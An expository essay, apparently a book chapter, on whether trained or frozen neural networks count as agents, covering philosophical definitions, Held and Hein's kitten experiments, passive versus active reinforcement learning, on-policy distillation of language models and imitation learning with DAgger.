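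Whether a network is still an agent after training is disputed. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a network learns a game this way and its developer then freezes the weights. If someone reverses the game's controls, most such networks will keep following the old policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent but that the learned policy, "in general", is not. An exception might be a network that, like the longer table, receives its own recent results as input.

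### Counting the process that made the system

The verdict on the thermostat changes if the system being tested includes its designers. If the designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues accept that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, and they say the same of a frozen policy together with its training. They think a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

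This makes the definition very inclusive. A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together meet the definition. That doesn't make the rock an agent on its own. By the same reasoning, a frozen network doesn't count as an agent just because the process that trained it does.

Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision also depends on which variables the modeller includes. They consider a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. If all three are in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the modeller leaves out the readings instead.

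Leaving out the creation process can still hide a system's goal-directed influence on people. One proposal for safer recommendation systems was to reward the system for clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. But developers usually build a user model from past data, which reflects how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the predictions would be different, and so would the system's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system may therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though the graph of a single recommendation doesn't show it.

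### Why past consequences might be enough

The philosopher Fred Dretske's account of behaviour in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) makes history central. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes *triggering causes*, which come just before an effect, from *structuring causes*, which explain why that trigger produces that effect. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat. A fall in temperature triggers the heater, while the structuring cause is whatever somebody did, perhaps years earlier, to connect the thermostat to the heater rather than to the washing machine.

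For Dretske, an animal acts on a belief when its own learning supplies the structuring cause, which is the reason an internal state came to cause a movement. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks, the pellets taste good, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so on Dretske's account the state comes to represent them, and the pecking it causes is an action.

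A frozen network can meet these conditions, because freezing its weights doesn't change how they came about. Dretske would have resisted this result because, as Butlin notes, he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

Ludwig objects that when people ask why someone did something, they aren't asking about the person's learning history. If you became convinced that you had come into existence five minutes ago, you would still explain your behaviour by your reasons. He also points out that one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour, depending on what else the person believes and wants. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall. A history in which one internal state came to cause one movement doesn't explain why the same state now causes another. Trained networks raise a similar problem when they meet situations unlike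 any in their training.

Butlin agrees with Dretske that history matters but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets them. It was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback on each output is the correct answer. AlexNet learned to respond selectively to pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

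Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning how far an output helps to bring about later success. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how this works. The program keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

*R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

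where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the best action there and *γ* is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose that *γ* is 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. Opening a door earns nothing, but it leads to a room where picking up a coin earns 10. After enough visits, the estimate for picking up the coin is close to 10. The error for opening the door is then about 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the program raises that estimate too, and learns to open the door because it leads to the coin. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

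In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) allows for several grades of agency. Reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal grade, and those that search ahead with a model of their environment may be said to act for reasons. Butlin concludes that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its weights are frozen, since its outputs still result from the right kind of learning, but that a network trained by supervised learning to copy its moves is not an agent, even if it plays identically. Butlin grants that the opposite view, that agency requires a present capacity to learn, has some attraction.

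The two definitions disagree in both directions.

| System | Kenton and colleagues, system alone | Kenton and colleagues, with creation process | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No: it has never learned |
| Headline program, still learning | Yes | Yes | No: its choices don't affect what it faces next |
| Network trained by reinforcement, then frozen | No, in general | Yes | Yes |
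| Frozen network trained to copy the one above | No, in general | Yes | No |

Both answers follow from Kenton and colleagues' definition, though they don't discuss the copy. The copy no longer adapts once its weights are frozen, but a different game would have produced a different teacher and therefore a different copy.

In 2022 Butlin also argued that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because during training its outputs never affect its later inputs. That argument doesn't cover many current models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use interactive environments to train models in planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes.

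### Compression, recovery and self-maintenance

Other definitions require neither a history of learning nor a policy that can still change. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes one. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly in terms of a goal. For example, if a mouse runs through a thousand mazes, "takes the shortest path to the cheese" can replace a list of every turn it makes. A frozen network can qualify, because only its behaviour counts.

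Kenton and colleagues raise two problems with this definition. The description of a single choice between left and right is already so short that citing a goal could not shorten it. The definition may also count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it depends only on what a system actually does. However, an observer can apply it to a record of past behaviour, without changing the world or repeating the training.

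Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines optimisation in terms of the whole system instead of the agent. In Kenton and colleagues' summary, an optimising system is any region of the world that reliably ends up in one of a few target states. Flint also requires it to keep heading there when perturbed. A house with a working thermostat fits this definition, and so could a robot controlled by a frozen network, if it gets back on course after a push. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. The definition also concerns perturbations rather than changes in the consequences of actions, and a robot that recovers from a push may still fail if someone reverses its steering.

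*Enactive* accounts, which treat mind as continuous with life, set a much higher standard for agency. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) describe two conditions. The first is autonomy, in which a system's processes continually produce and sustain one another and would break down without that mutual support. The second is adaptivity, in which the system regulates how it interacts with its environment to avoid conditions that would destroy it. The standard example is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from toxins. It has goals of its own because some outcomes are good or bad for its survival.

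An ordinary frozen network fails the first condition, because its weights stay intact on a disk whether or not anything uses them. More training wouldn't make the network maintain itself. Engineers have found it hard to build machines that maintain themselves, so some researchers aim instead for robots whose *habits* sustain themselves through repeated movement and sensation. A frozen policy seems to fail this standard too, because it persists without being used.

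This standard connects agency to where a system's goals come from, which was the subject of Jonas's complaint about cybernetics. Many systems that fail it can still pursue a goal that someone else has given them.

### Loops and measurements in 2026

Engineers have made the feedback loop part of the definition of an agent. Guo and colleagues define an agent as a system that perceives its environment, maintains a record of the task, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. They exclude single calls to a model and fixed scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change. So a language model with frozen weights is not an agent on its own, but the model and its harness together can be one. The required adaptation can happen within a single task, so it doesn't need a learning loop.

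*Agency as a functional kind*, published in *Mind & Language* in February 2026, proposes instead that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. Such a model might survive in frozen weights, but it might not stay accurate after the world changes.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, try to measure agency. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce the gap between predicted and actual sensory input. Their agents have explicit beliefs about the hidden state of the world and explicit preferences about what they will observe. They choose plans likely to lead to preferred observations or to reduce their uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues require that an agent's actions arise from its beliefs and preferences, follow rationally from them and be explainable in terms of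 them.

Their measure is *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what it expects to observe next:

*E* = max I(A;O)

Here I is the mutual information from the previous section, A is the action, O is the anticipated observation, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. On a dry floor, the mouse's two actions would give it 1 bit of empowerment over its position. With *p* = 0.75 they give 0.19 bits, and with *p* = 0.5 they give none, because the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whichever action it takes.

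Wilson and colleagues report that empowerment separates zero, intermediate and high levels of agency in simulated agents in a small T-shaped maze. But empowerment measures something different from the mouse test. It would still be 0.19 bits if there were no cheese, or if *p* were 0.25, which would reverse the best choice. It is also calculated from what the agent expects to observe, so it would stay at 0.19 bits if the floor became completely random but the agent's model didn't change. A high score therefore doesn't show that the real consequences of action are reaching the agent.

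### Evidence between the two views

On a *live-loop view*, a system is an agent only if it can still respond to changes in what its actions do. On a *history view*, it is enough that past consequences shaped its behaviour in the right way. Part of the dispute is about the word "agent", since Butlin could agree with Kenton and colleagues on every fact about a frozen network and still classify it differently. Experiments can show which facts help predict what the network does.

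Suppose researchers train four programs on the mouse's task until all of them go right. The first continues to learn. The second learned from rewards but now has frozen weights and receives no information about earlier trials. The third is also frozen, but it receives the results of earlier trials as input. The fourth was trained by supervised learning to copy the second, and it is frozen too. The researchers then change *p* from 0.75 to 0.25.

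The second and fourth programs drop from 70% success to 30% and stay there. The first should recover as it learns to go left. The third may recover too, if the ice sometimes changed during its training and it learned to use earlier results. In this case, the live-loop view is right about what matters, which is whether a program still adjusts to its results. The second and fourth programs have different histories, but anyone who knows their policies can predict both equally well without knowing those histories.

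An agent's training history could be more useful in a task so large that nobody can write out the whole policy. Researchers could match a reward-trained network and its copy on familiar situations, then compare them in new ones. If the reward-trained network consistently reached the goal more often, researchers could have used its history to predict a difference that they couldn't have predicted from its earlier behaviour. That difference must lie in the present weights, as a defender of the live-loop view could point out, but the training record may still be the easiest way to learn what those weights will do.

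No such experiment is possible if the two networks have identical weights, because they will behave identically in identical conditions. Butlin would still say that only one of them acts, and similarly accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, is not at first an agent. In such cases the history view makes no further prediction about behaviour, so it can be defended only as an account of what explains the behaviour or what standards the behaviour should meet.

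The third program is the most informative about frozen networks. If it recovers, a network with fixed weights can still respond to the consequences of its actions through its inputs. Researchers could then try changes that its training never included, such as a floor that moves the mouse according to its previous choice rather than its current one. If the program adapts to reversed ice but not to this delay, its training has limited which new consequences it can respond to.

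## Carried kittens and game-playing programs that only watch

The copy in the mouse experiment could easily match its teacher because it only had to choose between left and right. In a larger task, a learner may see every result of another agent's actions and still act badly when it has to act itself. Learning to act from data that the learner's own actions did not produce is called *passive* (or *offline*) learning. The learner's parameters change in response to results, but its choices do not affect which results it sees.

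### Ten pairs of kittens

Richard Held and Alan Hein tested passive learning in animals in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, each pair from a different litter. For three hours a day, they attached each pair to a kind of roundabout inside a lit cylinder with striped walls. The active kitten walked while the passive kitten rode in a basket. When the active kitten circled, turned, crouched or moved towards the centre, a mechanical linkage moved the passive kitten in the same way. The passive kitten's feet only slid along the floor. Both kittens could move their heads, and neither could see its own legs or the other kitten.

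Held and Hein then tested whether sight guided the kittens' movements. If someone carries a normal kitten down towards the edge of a table, it stretches out its paws before it gets there. Every active kitten did this after at most 63 hours on the roundabout, and most did it after about 33. No passive kitten did it after the same exposure as its partner. Blinking at an approaching hand followed the same pattern.

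Both kittens in each pair faced the *visual cliff* on the day the active kitten first stretched out its paws, and again the next day. The cliff is a bridge with a drop that looks shallow on one side and deep on the other. Each kitten stepped off it 12 times. The active kittens chose the shallow side in all 120 trials, whereas the passive kittens chose it in 64 of 120. Each passive kitten chose it four to eight times, about what chance would produce.

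Later accounts disagree about how long the exposure lasted. *HARD-TO-FIND CLASSICS 10*, a teaching summary of the experiment, gives six weeks, while *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) gives eight. Neither figure describes the exposure before the main comparison. The slowest pair reached its first cliff test after 63 hours of exposure, or about three weeks at three hours a day.

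The passive kittens' eyes and legs seemed to work. Their pupils shrank in bright light, their eyes followed a moving hand, and they placed their paws on a table normally once they had touched it. Passive kittens that Held and Hein retested after two days in the light had caught up with the active ones, so lasting damage is an unlikely explanation.

### Sight, practice or attention

The result shows that the passive kittens didn't use what they saw to guide their movements, but not that they saw the world differently. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, describe the objection that both kittens may have had the same visual experience, and that the passive one just hadn't had a chance to learn which movements went with it. This objection matters a great deal for theories of perception but less for how an agent learns to act, because either way the passive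 kitten lacked a skill that its partner had learned from the same sights.

In 1970, Hein, Held and Gower addressed a related concern, that being carried had made the kittens generally reluctant to respond to what they saw. According to Bermejo and colleagues, each kitten alternated between walking with only one eye open and being carried with only the other open. It passed the cliff test when using the eye that had been open while it walked, and failed when using the other. The kitten's legs, temperament and experience of walking were the same in both tests, so they cannot explain the difference.

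Attention could still explain the result, because a kitten may look less carefully while something is carrying it. Walk, Shepherd and Miller tested this explanation in 1988 with two passive conditions. Some kittens stayed still and watched toy cars race round a track. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads to close a switch. Kittens in both conditions could tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not.

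The go-cart kittens are weak evidence against Held and Hein, because these kittens controlled their own movement, using their necks instead of their legs. The kittens that watched toy cars are stronger evidence, because nothing they did moved the cars or their own bodies through the room. Froese and Ortiz-Garin reply that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes and learn how the view changed when they did. But Held and Hein's passive kittens could do the same in 1963, and they still failed the visual tests.

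Experiments on adults gave mixed results too. Held and his colleagues had people wear prisms that shifted their view sideways. People who walked around learned to compensate, but people in a wheelchair did not, whether an experimenter pushed them or they drove it themselves. This suggests that controlling one's movement isn't enough if it is a different kind of movement from the one being learned. But several other groups could not reproduce the difference between active and passive movement, and according to Bermejo and colleagues, most researchers came to think that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

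A later experiment with pairs of mice shows how hard it is to remove an animal's control without changing anything else. Each mouse had its head fixed in place and stood on a large ball in front of a screen. When the active mouse walked, its screen changed to match, and the passive mouse's ball and screen moved in the same way. The visual part of the brain developed poorly in the passive mice. But a passive mouse could try to walk one way while its ball turned the other, so its movements had no consistent relation to what it saw. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that this inconsistency, rather than the lack of control, might have done the harm.

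### Two networks and one set of controls

Researchers can give two artificial learners exactly the same data, and neither learner can be bored or frightened. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modelled their setup on the kitten experiment and called it a *tandem*, after the bicycle on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers.

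Their programs learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning, the method by which a program learned to open a door because a coin lay behind it. A game has far too many possible screens for a table of estimates, so a neural network estimates the future reward of each action from the screen. After an action, training corrects the estimate for that action by adjusting the network's weights. The same weights produce all the estimates, so correcting one estimate also shifts others. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

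In the tandem, the active network played the game and stored its most recent million steps. The passive network started with different random weights but trained on the same batches of stored steps as the active network, in the same order and with the same update rule. It played only in test games, which measured its score and were never used for training. The researchers tested both networks after every million of the active network's 200 million steps.

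The passive network generally failed to learn well from data that the active one had learned well from. The researchers found this across 57 Atari games, in simpler control tasks, and with a different type of learning program. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations the active network met, averaged over the Atari games.

The active and passive networks tended to agree about the value of the action that the active network would take, but their estimates for the other actions were less closely related. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors grew as training went on.

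The passive network had a working feedback loop within each test game, because it received each new screen and could respond to it. But the results of its own choices had no way to change its weights.

### How an untried action gets overrated

Suppose that in some situation moving left earns 10 points in the long run and moving right earns 2. The active network nearly always goes left, so both networks train on many examples of moving left and very few of moving right. Their estimates for moving right depend mostly on how their weights happen to generalise from other situations.

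Suppose the active network's estimate for right drifts up to 12. The network goes right, earns 2, and training brings the estimate down. If the passive network makes the same mistake, training doesn't correct it, because the active network keeps playing left and the data still contain hardly any examples of right. The passive network's estimate can stay at 12 until a test game, when it goes right and loses the points.

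An equally large error in the other direction would do no harm here, because if the passive network estimates the value of going right at −8, it still goes left. Errors change its behaviour only when they make a worse action look better than the best one, and a program that always takes the action with the highest estimate will act on any such error. More actions therefore mean more chances to go wrong. If each inferior action has an independent 5% chance of looking better than the best one, the network has about a 10% chance of choosing badly in a given situation in a game with three actions. With 18 actions, the most an Atari joystick allows, the chance is 58%. Pong, where the passive network did comparatively well, has only three actions, and Ostrovski and colleagues add that in much of the game a wrong move has no lasting effect.

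A bad choice can also lead to screens the active network rarely reaches, where the passive network's estimates are even less reliable. Programs that copy an expert have the same problem.

### An exact copy that gets worse

The two networks in the tandem began with different weights, so a small initial difference may have grown. To rule this out, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a single network, then made two identical copies of it. They froze one copy, which kept playing without learning. The other copy kept learning, but only from the frozen copy's games.

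In all but the easiest games, the passive learner's performance collapsed soon after the split, and it would have done better if it had stopped learning. This setup ought to be the easiest possible case for a passive learner, because it already plays well and its data at first come from a policy identical to its own.

The frozen copy almost always takes the action it rates highest, so its games contain little evidence about the alternatives. Each update to the learning copy's weights can still shift its estimates for those alternatives, and no new data correct them. When the researchers froze the stored data instead of the player, performance fell more slowly but in a similar way. The stored data came from many successive versions of the network, which had rated different actions highest, so they covered the alternatives somewhat better.

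One possible cause was *bootstrapping*, the use of the network's own estimates of later reward as part of its training target. An inflated estimate for one situation can then inflate the estimates for all the situations that lead to it. When the passive network used the active network's estimates as targets, it no longer overestimated compared with the active network, but the gap between their scores narrowed only slightly. In the experiment with identical copies, the researchers also removed bootstrapping completely and trained the learner to predict the total rewards that the frozen copy later received. The learner predicted these rewards well for the usual actions but misjudged the unusual ones, and it played as badly as before.

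The other tests suggest that the cause is a combination of data that cover too few actions and a network that generalises too freely from those data.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on the passive network |
|---|---|
| The active network takes more random actions | It scores closer to the active network |
| The game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the last one | Little difference |
| The passive network trains on a larger store of past steps | It falls behind more slowly, but still falls well behind |
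| The passive network makes more updates on the same data | It gets worse |
| Both networks are wider (more units per layer) | The gap tends to shrink |
| Both networks are deeper (more layers) | The gap tends to grow |
| The passive network shares all layers but the last with the active one | It matches the active network |

The changes in the first two rows both add randomness, but only random choices by the player add actions to the data that it would not otherwise have taken in those situations. The fourth row rules out the possibility that the passive network just needed more time to learn from the data.

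In another test, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's outputs instead of learning from rewards. This closed most of the gap, and all of it in some games. The active network produces an estimate for every action, including those it doesn't take, so the passive network also had targets for actions that were rarely taken. It still never acted in training, but it received most of the information that acting would have given it.

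### How much acting is enough

A passive learner needs to produce only part of the data it learns from. In a further experiment, both networks played and stored their own games, but one learned from a mixture of the two stores. When 10% to 20% of the mixture came from its own games, the gap shrank substantially. At 50%, the gap disappeared.

A small share of self-generated data can do so much because it includes the network's own mistakes. When a network overrates an action, it takes that action, and the disappointing result soon appears in its data. Another player's data contain the same action only by chance. Unlike a fixed record, the network's own data also change as its errors change.

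Ostrovski and colleagues go further and conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data. They limit the claim to programs without strong restrictions on what they learn. Their experiments mostly used one family of programs that was already several years old, so the results don't show that every passive learner must fail.

### Programs that learn well from a fixed record

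Researchers had already found ways to make offline reinforcement learning work better. One is pessimism. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a penalty to the usual training error. For each situation *s* in the data, where the recorded player took action *a*, the penalty is proportional to

log Σ exp *Q(s, a′)* − *Q(s, a)*

where the sum runs over all the actions *a′* that the player could have taken. The first term is close to the highest estimate, so the penalty is large when some other action looks better than the recorded one. In the example above, with estimates of 10 for left and 12 for right, a recorded move to the left gives a penalty of about 2.1. If training lowers the estimate for right to 8, the penalty falls to about 0.1, and the program goes left again.

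Kumar and colleagues report that their method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. Pessimism makes the program less likely to act on estimates that the data don't support, but the program still doesn't learn what going right would earn. If right were really worth 15, an active learner that tried it would find out, whereas a pessimistic offline learner might always avoid it.

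A larger and more varied record also helps. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi used everything that a Q-learning program had experienced while it learned each of 60 Atari games. Some programs trained only on this record, without pessimism, played better than the fully trained program that had produced it.

Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the amount of data explains why their own results were so much worse. The full record held 200 million steps, while the tandem's store held one million. The researchers also tried a learning method that had done better than ordinary Q-learning on the full record. As a passive learner in the tandem, it did much better in some games but worse in others.

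The variety of the games probably matters more than the number of steps. In the experiment with identical networks, the frozen copy produced many games, but its partner's performance still collapsed because they all came from one policy. The full record came from a program that kept overrating actions during training, trying them and correcting its estimates. An offline learner can benefit from those corrections as long as its own mistakes resemble the ones in the record.

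So the tandem result holds in a narrower form. A program can learn to act from data alone if the data already contain the consequences of the actions it is likely to choose, or if something stops it from taking actions that the data don't cover. Otherwise it needs some experience of its own.

### Language models that train on their own answers

Developers of language models face the same choice between kinds of data. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns passively by reproducing answers that people or other models have written. In *on-policy learning*, which includes reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, the model writes answers with its current weights, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores give the model feedback on its own actions, although they may come from a grading program or another model rather than from events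 in the outside world.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then measured how much it had forgotten of its other abilities. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but at equal scores the model trained by reinforcement learning, which learned from its own answers, had forgotten much less. Unlike in the tandem, passive learning worked on the task being trained, but it damaged performance on tasks outside the training data.

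They explain the difference by how much training changes the model. Suppose a task accepts any even digit as correct, and that before training a model answers 4 with probability 0.6, 0 with probability 0.1, and some odd digit otherwise. If the model samples its own answers and learns to match the correct ones, it will answer 4 with probability 0.6/0.7, or 86%. If it instead learns from examples in which the answer is always 0, it will also score 100%, but training has to change it more, replacing its most likely answer with one it rarely gave.

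The *KL divergence* measures the size of such a change. One version averages log₂(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. For the model that learned from its own answers, the ratio is 1/0.7 for each answer, so the divergence is 0.5 bits. For the model that always answers 0, the divergence is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits.

In a small network trained on a similar digit task, the divergence from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used, and in the language model it explained 71%. The researchers also checked whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. A method that used only the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as full reinforcement learning, while an offline method that used both right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

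Their most telling test used the digit task, where they could calculate which correct answers would change the network least. A network given supervised fine-tuning on those answers forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. The network's own answers helped because they were close to what it already did, not because it had produced them. In a realistic task, the easiest way to get such answers is to let the model write them.

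*On-policy distillation* gives a model much more detailed feedback on its own answers. A smaller student model writes an answer, and a larger teacher model computes its own probability for each successive word or part of a word. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the student receives a penalty of log₂(0.5/0.05), about 3.3 bits, for that word. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from texts that the teacher wrote, so it gets no feedback on situations that only its own mistakes would lead to.

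The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) compares these methods on a model with 8 billion weights. After ordinary distillation, the model solved 55.0% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Further training by reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Both methods used the student's own answers, so the difference reflects the quality of the feedback. Reinforcement learning typically gives one score for a whole answer, while the teacher model provides feedback on every word.

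Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found a similar advantage in *On-Policy Distillation*. Their student reached 60% on the same competition after learning from 400,000 of a teacher's answers. They estimated it would need about two million to reach 70%. On-policy distillation took it from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

Lu and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles the experiment with identical Atari networks. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on a fixed set of its own answers. Its ability to follow instructions got worse, even though it was already producing such answers. They explain that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's full range of answers, so each update changes the model a little. The stored answers then no longer quite match what the model would produce, and training on them becomes passive. A fixed teacher that grades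 fresh answers avoids this problem because its grades can correct the student's drift.

The same method can repair damage from passive training. Lu and colleagues trained a model on a company's internal documents, mixed with general conversation to limit forgetting. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. They then used the original model as the teacher for on-policy distillation on general conversation. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose further, to 41%.

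A method from 2026 reduces the need for a separate teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues give one copy of a model an expert's demonstration and have another copy answer without it. The first copy then grades the second's answer word by word. The model learned new tasks better than with supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, and forgot less. Both methods rely on passive data from an expert, but self-distillation has the model use the data to judge its own attempts.

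On-policy training, unlike passive training, works poorly when the model's own attempts are bad. If a model never produces a correct answer, reinforcement learning has no success to make more likely. A teacher's comments also help less when the student's attempts are so poor that the teacher can give little useful guidance on how to continue them. This is one reason the students in both distillation studies learned from a teacher's texts before learning from their own.

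## Programs that copy an expert

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. Each recorded moment pairs a picture of the road with the position of the steering wheel, and training adjusts the program until it can predict the wheel's position from the picture. Researchers call this *behavioural cloning*, and it is the simplest form of *imitation learning*.

When the program drives, it has a within-task loop, because each turn of the wheel changes the next picture. But none of its training pictures resulted from its own mistakes, so it has no learning loop. A good driver seldom drifts towards the ditch, so the recordings rarely show how to steer away from it. Unlike the passive Atari networks, a copying program doesn't estimate the value of actions, but its mistakes can still take it into situations its data don't cover.

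### A small error rate on a long drive

Suppose the program has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step drive. If it corrects every mistake at the next step, it spends about 100 × 0.01 = 1 step off course on average.

Now suppose that one mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory and it never gets back. It is still on course after *t* steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, so the average number of steps off course is

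Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 62.8 = 37.2

where the sum runs from *t* = 1 to 100. The two programs have the same error rate on the expert's recordings, so a test on those recordings couldn't tell them apart.

The gap widens on longer drives. With an error rate of 0.1%, the program that never recovers spends 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the steps off course, because the program has twice as many chances to leave the road and, on average, about twice as many steps remaining when it does. For the program that recovers, the number only doubles, from 0.1 steps to 0.2.

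Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the copy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²*ε*, where *T* is the number of steps and *ε* is the copy's error rate in the situations the expert meets. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10, about twice the 4.9 above. A program that makes all its mistakes early can reach the bound. If it has a 10% chance of error at the first step and none later, its average error rate is still 0.1%, but an error at the first step can lose all 100 steps, so it loses 10% × 100 = 10 steps on average.

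Programs that produce sequences of text can have the same problem. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Suppose the correct output is all zeros, and the program copies its previous digit but switches between 0 and 1 by mistake 1% of the time. On average it gets about 29 of 100 digits wrong, because each mistake persists until another one reverses it.

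### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's advice on the situations that the learner actually gets into:

1. Record the expert driving, and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. Let that policy drive, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
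4. Add the situations and the expert's answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the policy that performs best in a test.

In the early rounds, the expert can also take over at random moments, so a poor policy doesn't spend the whole drive stuck in one place.

DAgger gives the program a learning loop, because the program's own driving now determines which situations it trains on. But the feedback is the expert's answer, not the result of the drive. On-policy distillation has much the same structure, with a larger language model as the expert.

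According to the main theorem, after enough rounds, the total cost of the best policy that DAgger produces exceeds the expert's by at most about *uTε*, plus a constant. Here *ε* is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations that the successive policies reached. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course at the next step, *u* is 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most about 1 to the total cost, plus the constant. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, the expert cannot recover, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again.

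The proof relies on *no-regret* training methods. Each policy's error is measured in the situations that it reached itself, and over many rounds the average of these errors approaches the error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one policy must do as well as the average, and that policy performs well in the situations that its own driving creates.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A human steered, and a simple linear program learned to predict the joystick position from the image. When the program trained only on the human's laps, it kept falling off, and further laps didn't help because most were nearly identical. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds of about one lap each, and never after 15.

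In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against obstacles because no recording showed what to do there. DAgger added such positions to the training data, and the copy learned to get free.

### When recordings are enough

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead ask how many recordings a program needs to copy an expert well. They find that long tasks can require far fewer than the bound suggests.

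Their argument is about whole drives rather than single steps. Until the copy first disagrees with the expert, it faces the same situations the expert would have faced. So if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that a drive contains any disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. The expert's recordings can therefore show how often the copy's own drives would contain a disagreement.

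Suppose a program has 200 recordings of an expert's drives and 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is the expert's, and it picks a rule that matches every recording. A rule that disagrees with the expert somewhere on 5% of drives has a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance of matching all 200, or about 1 in 28,500. The chance that any of the 1,000 rules disagrees on at least 5% of drives and still matches every recording is under 4%, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000. So the chosen rule has a better than 96% chance of disagreeing with the expert on fewer than 5% of drives. A disagreement can ruin at most the whole drive, so the average loss is then at most 5% of a drive, and this limit grows in proportion to the drive's length instead of the square of the length.

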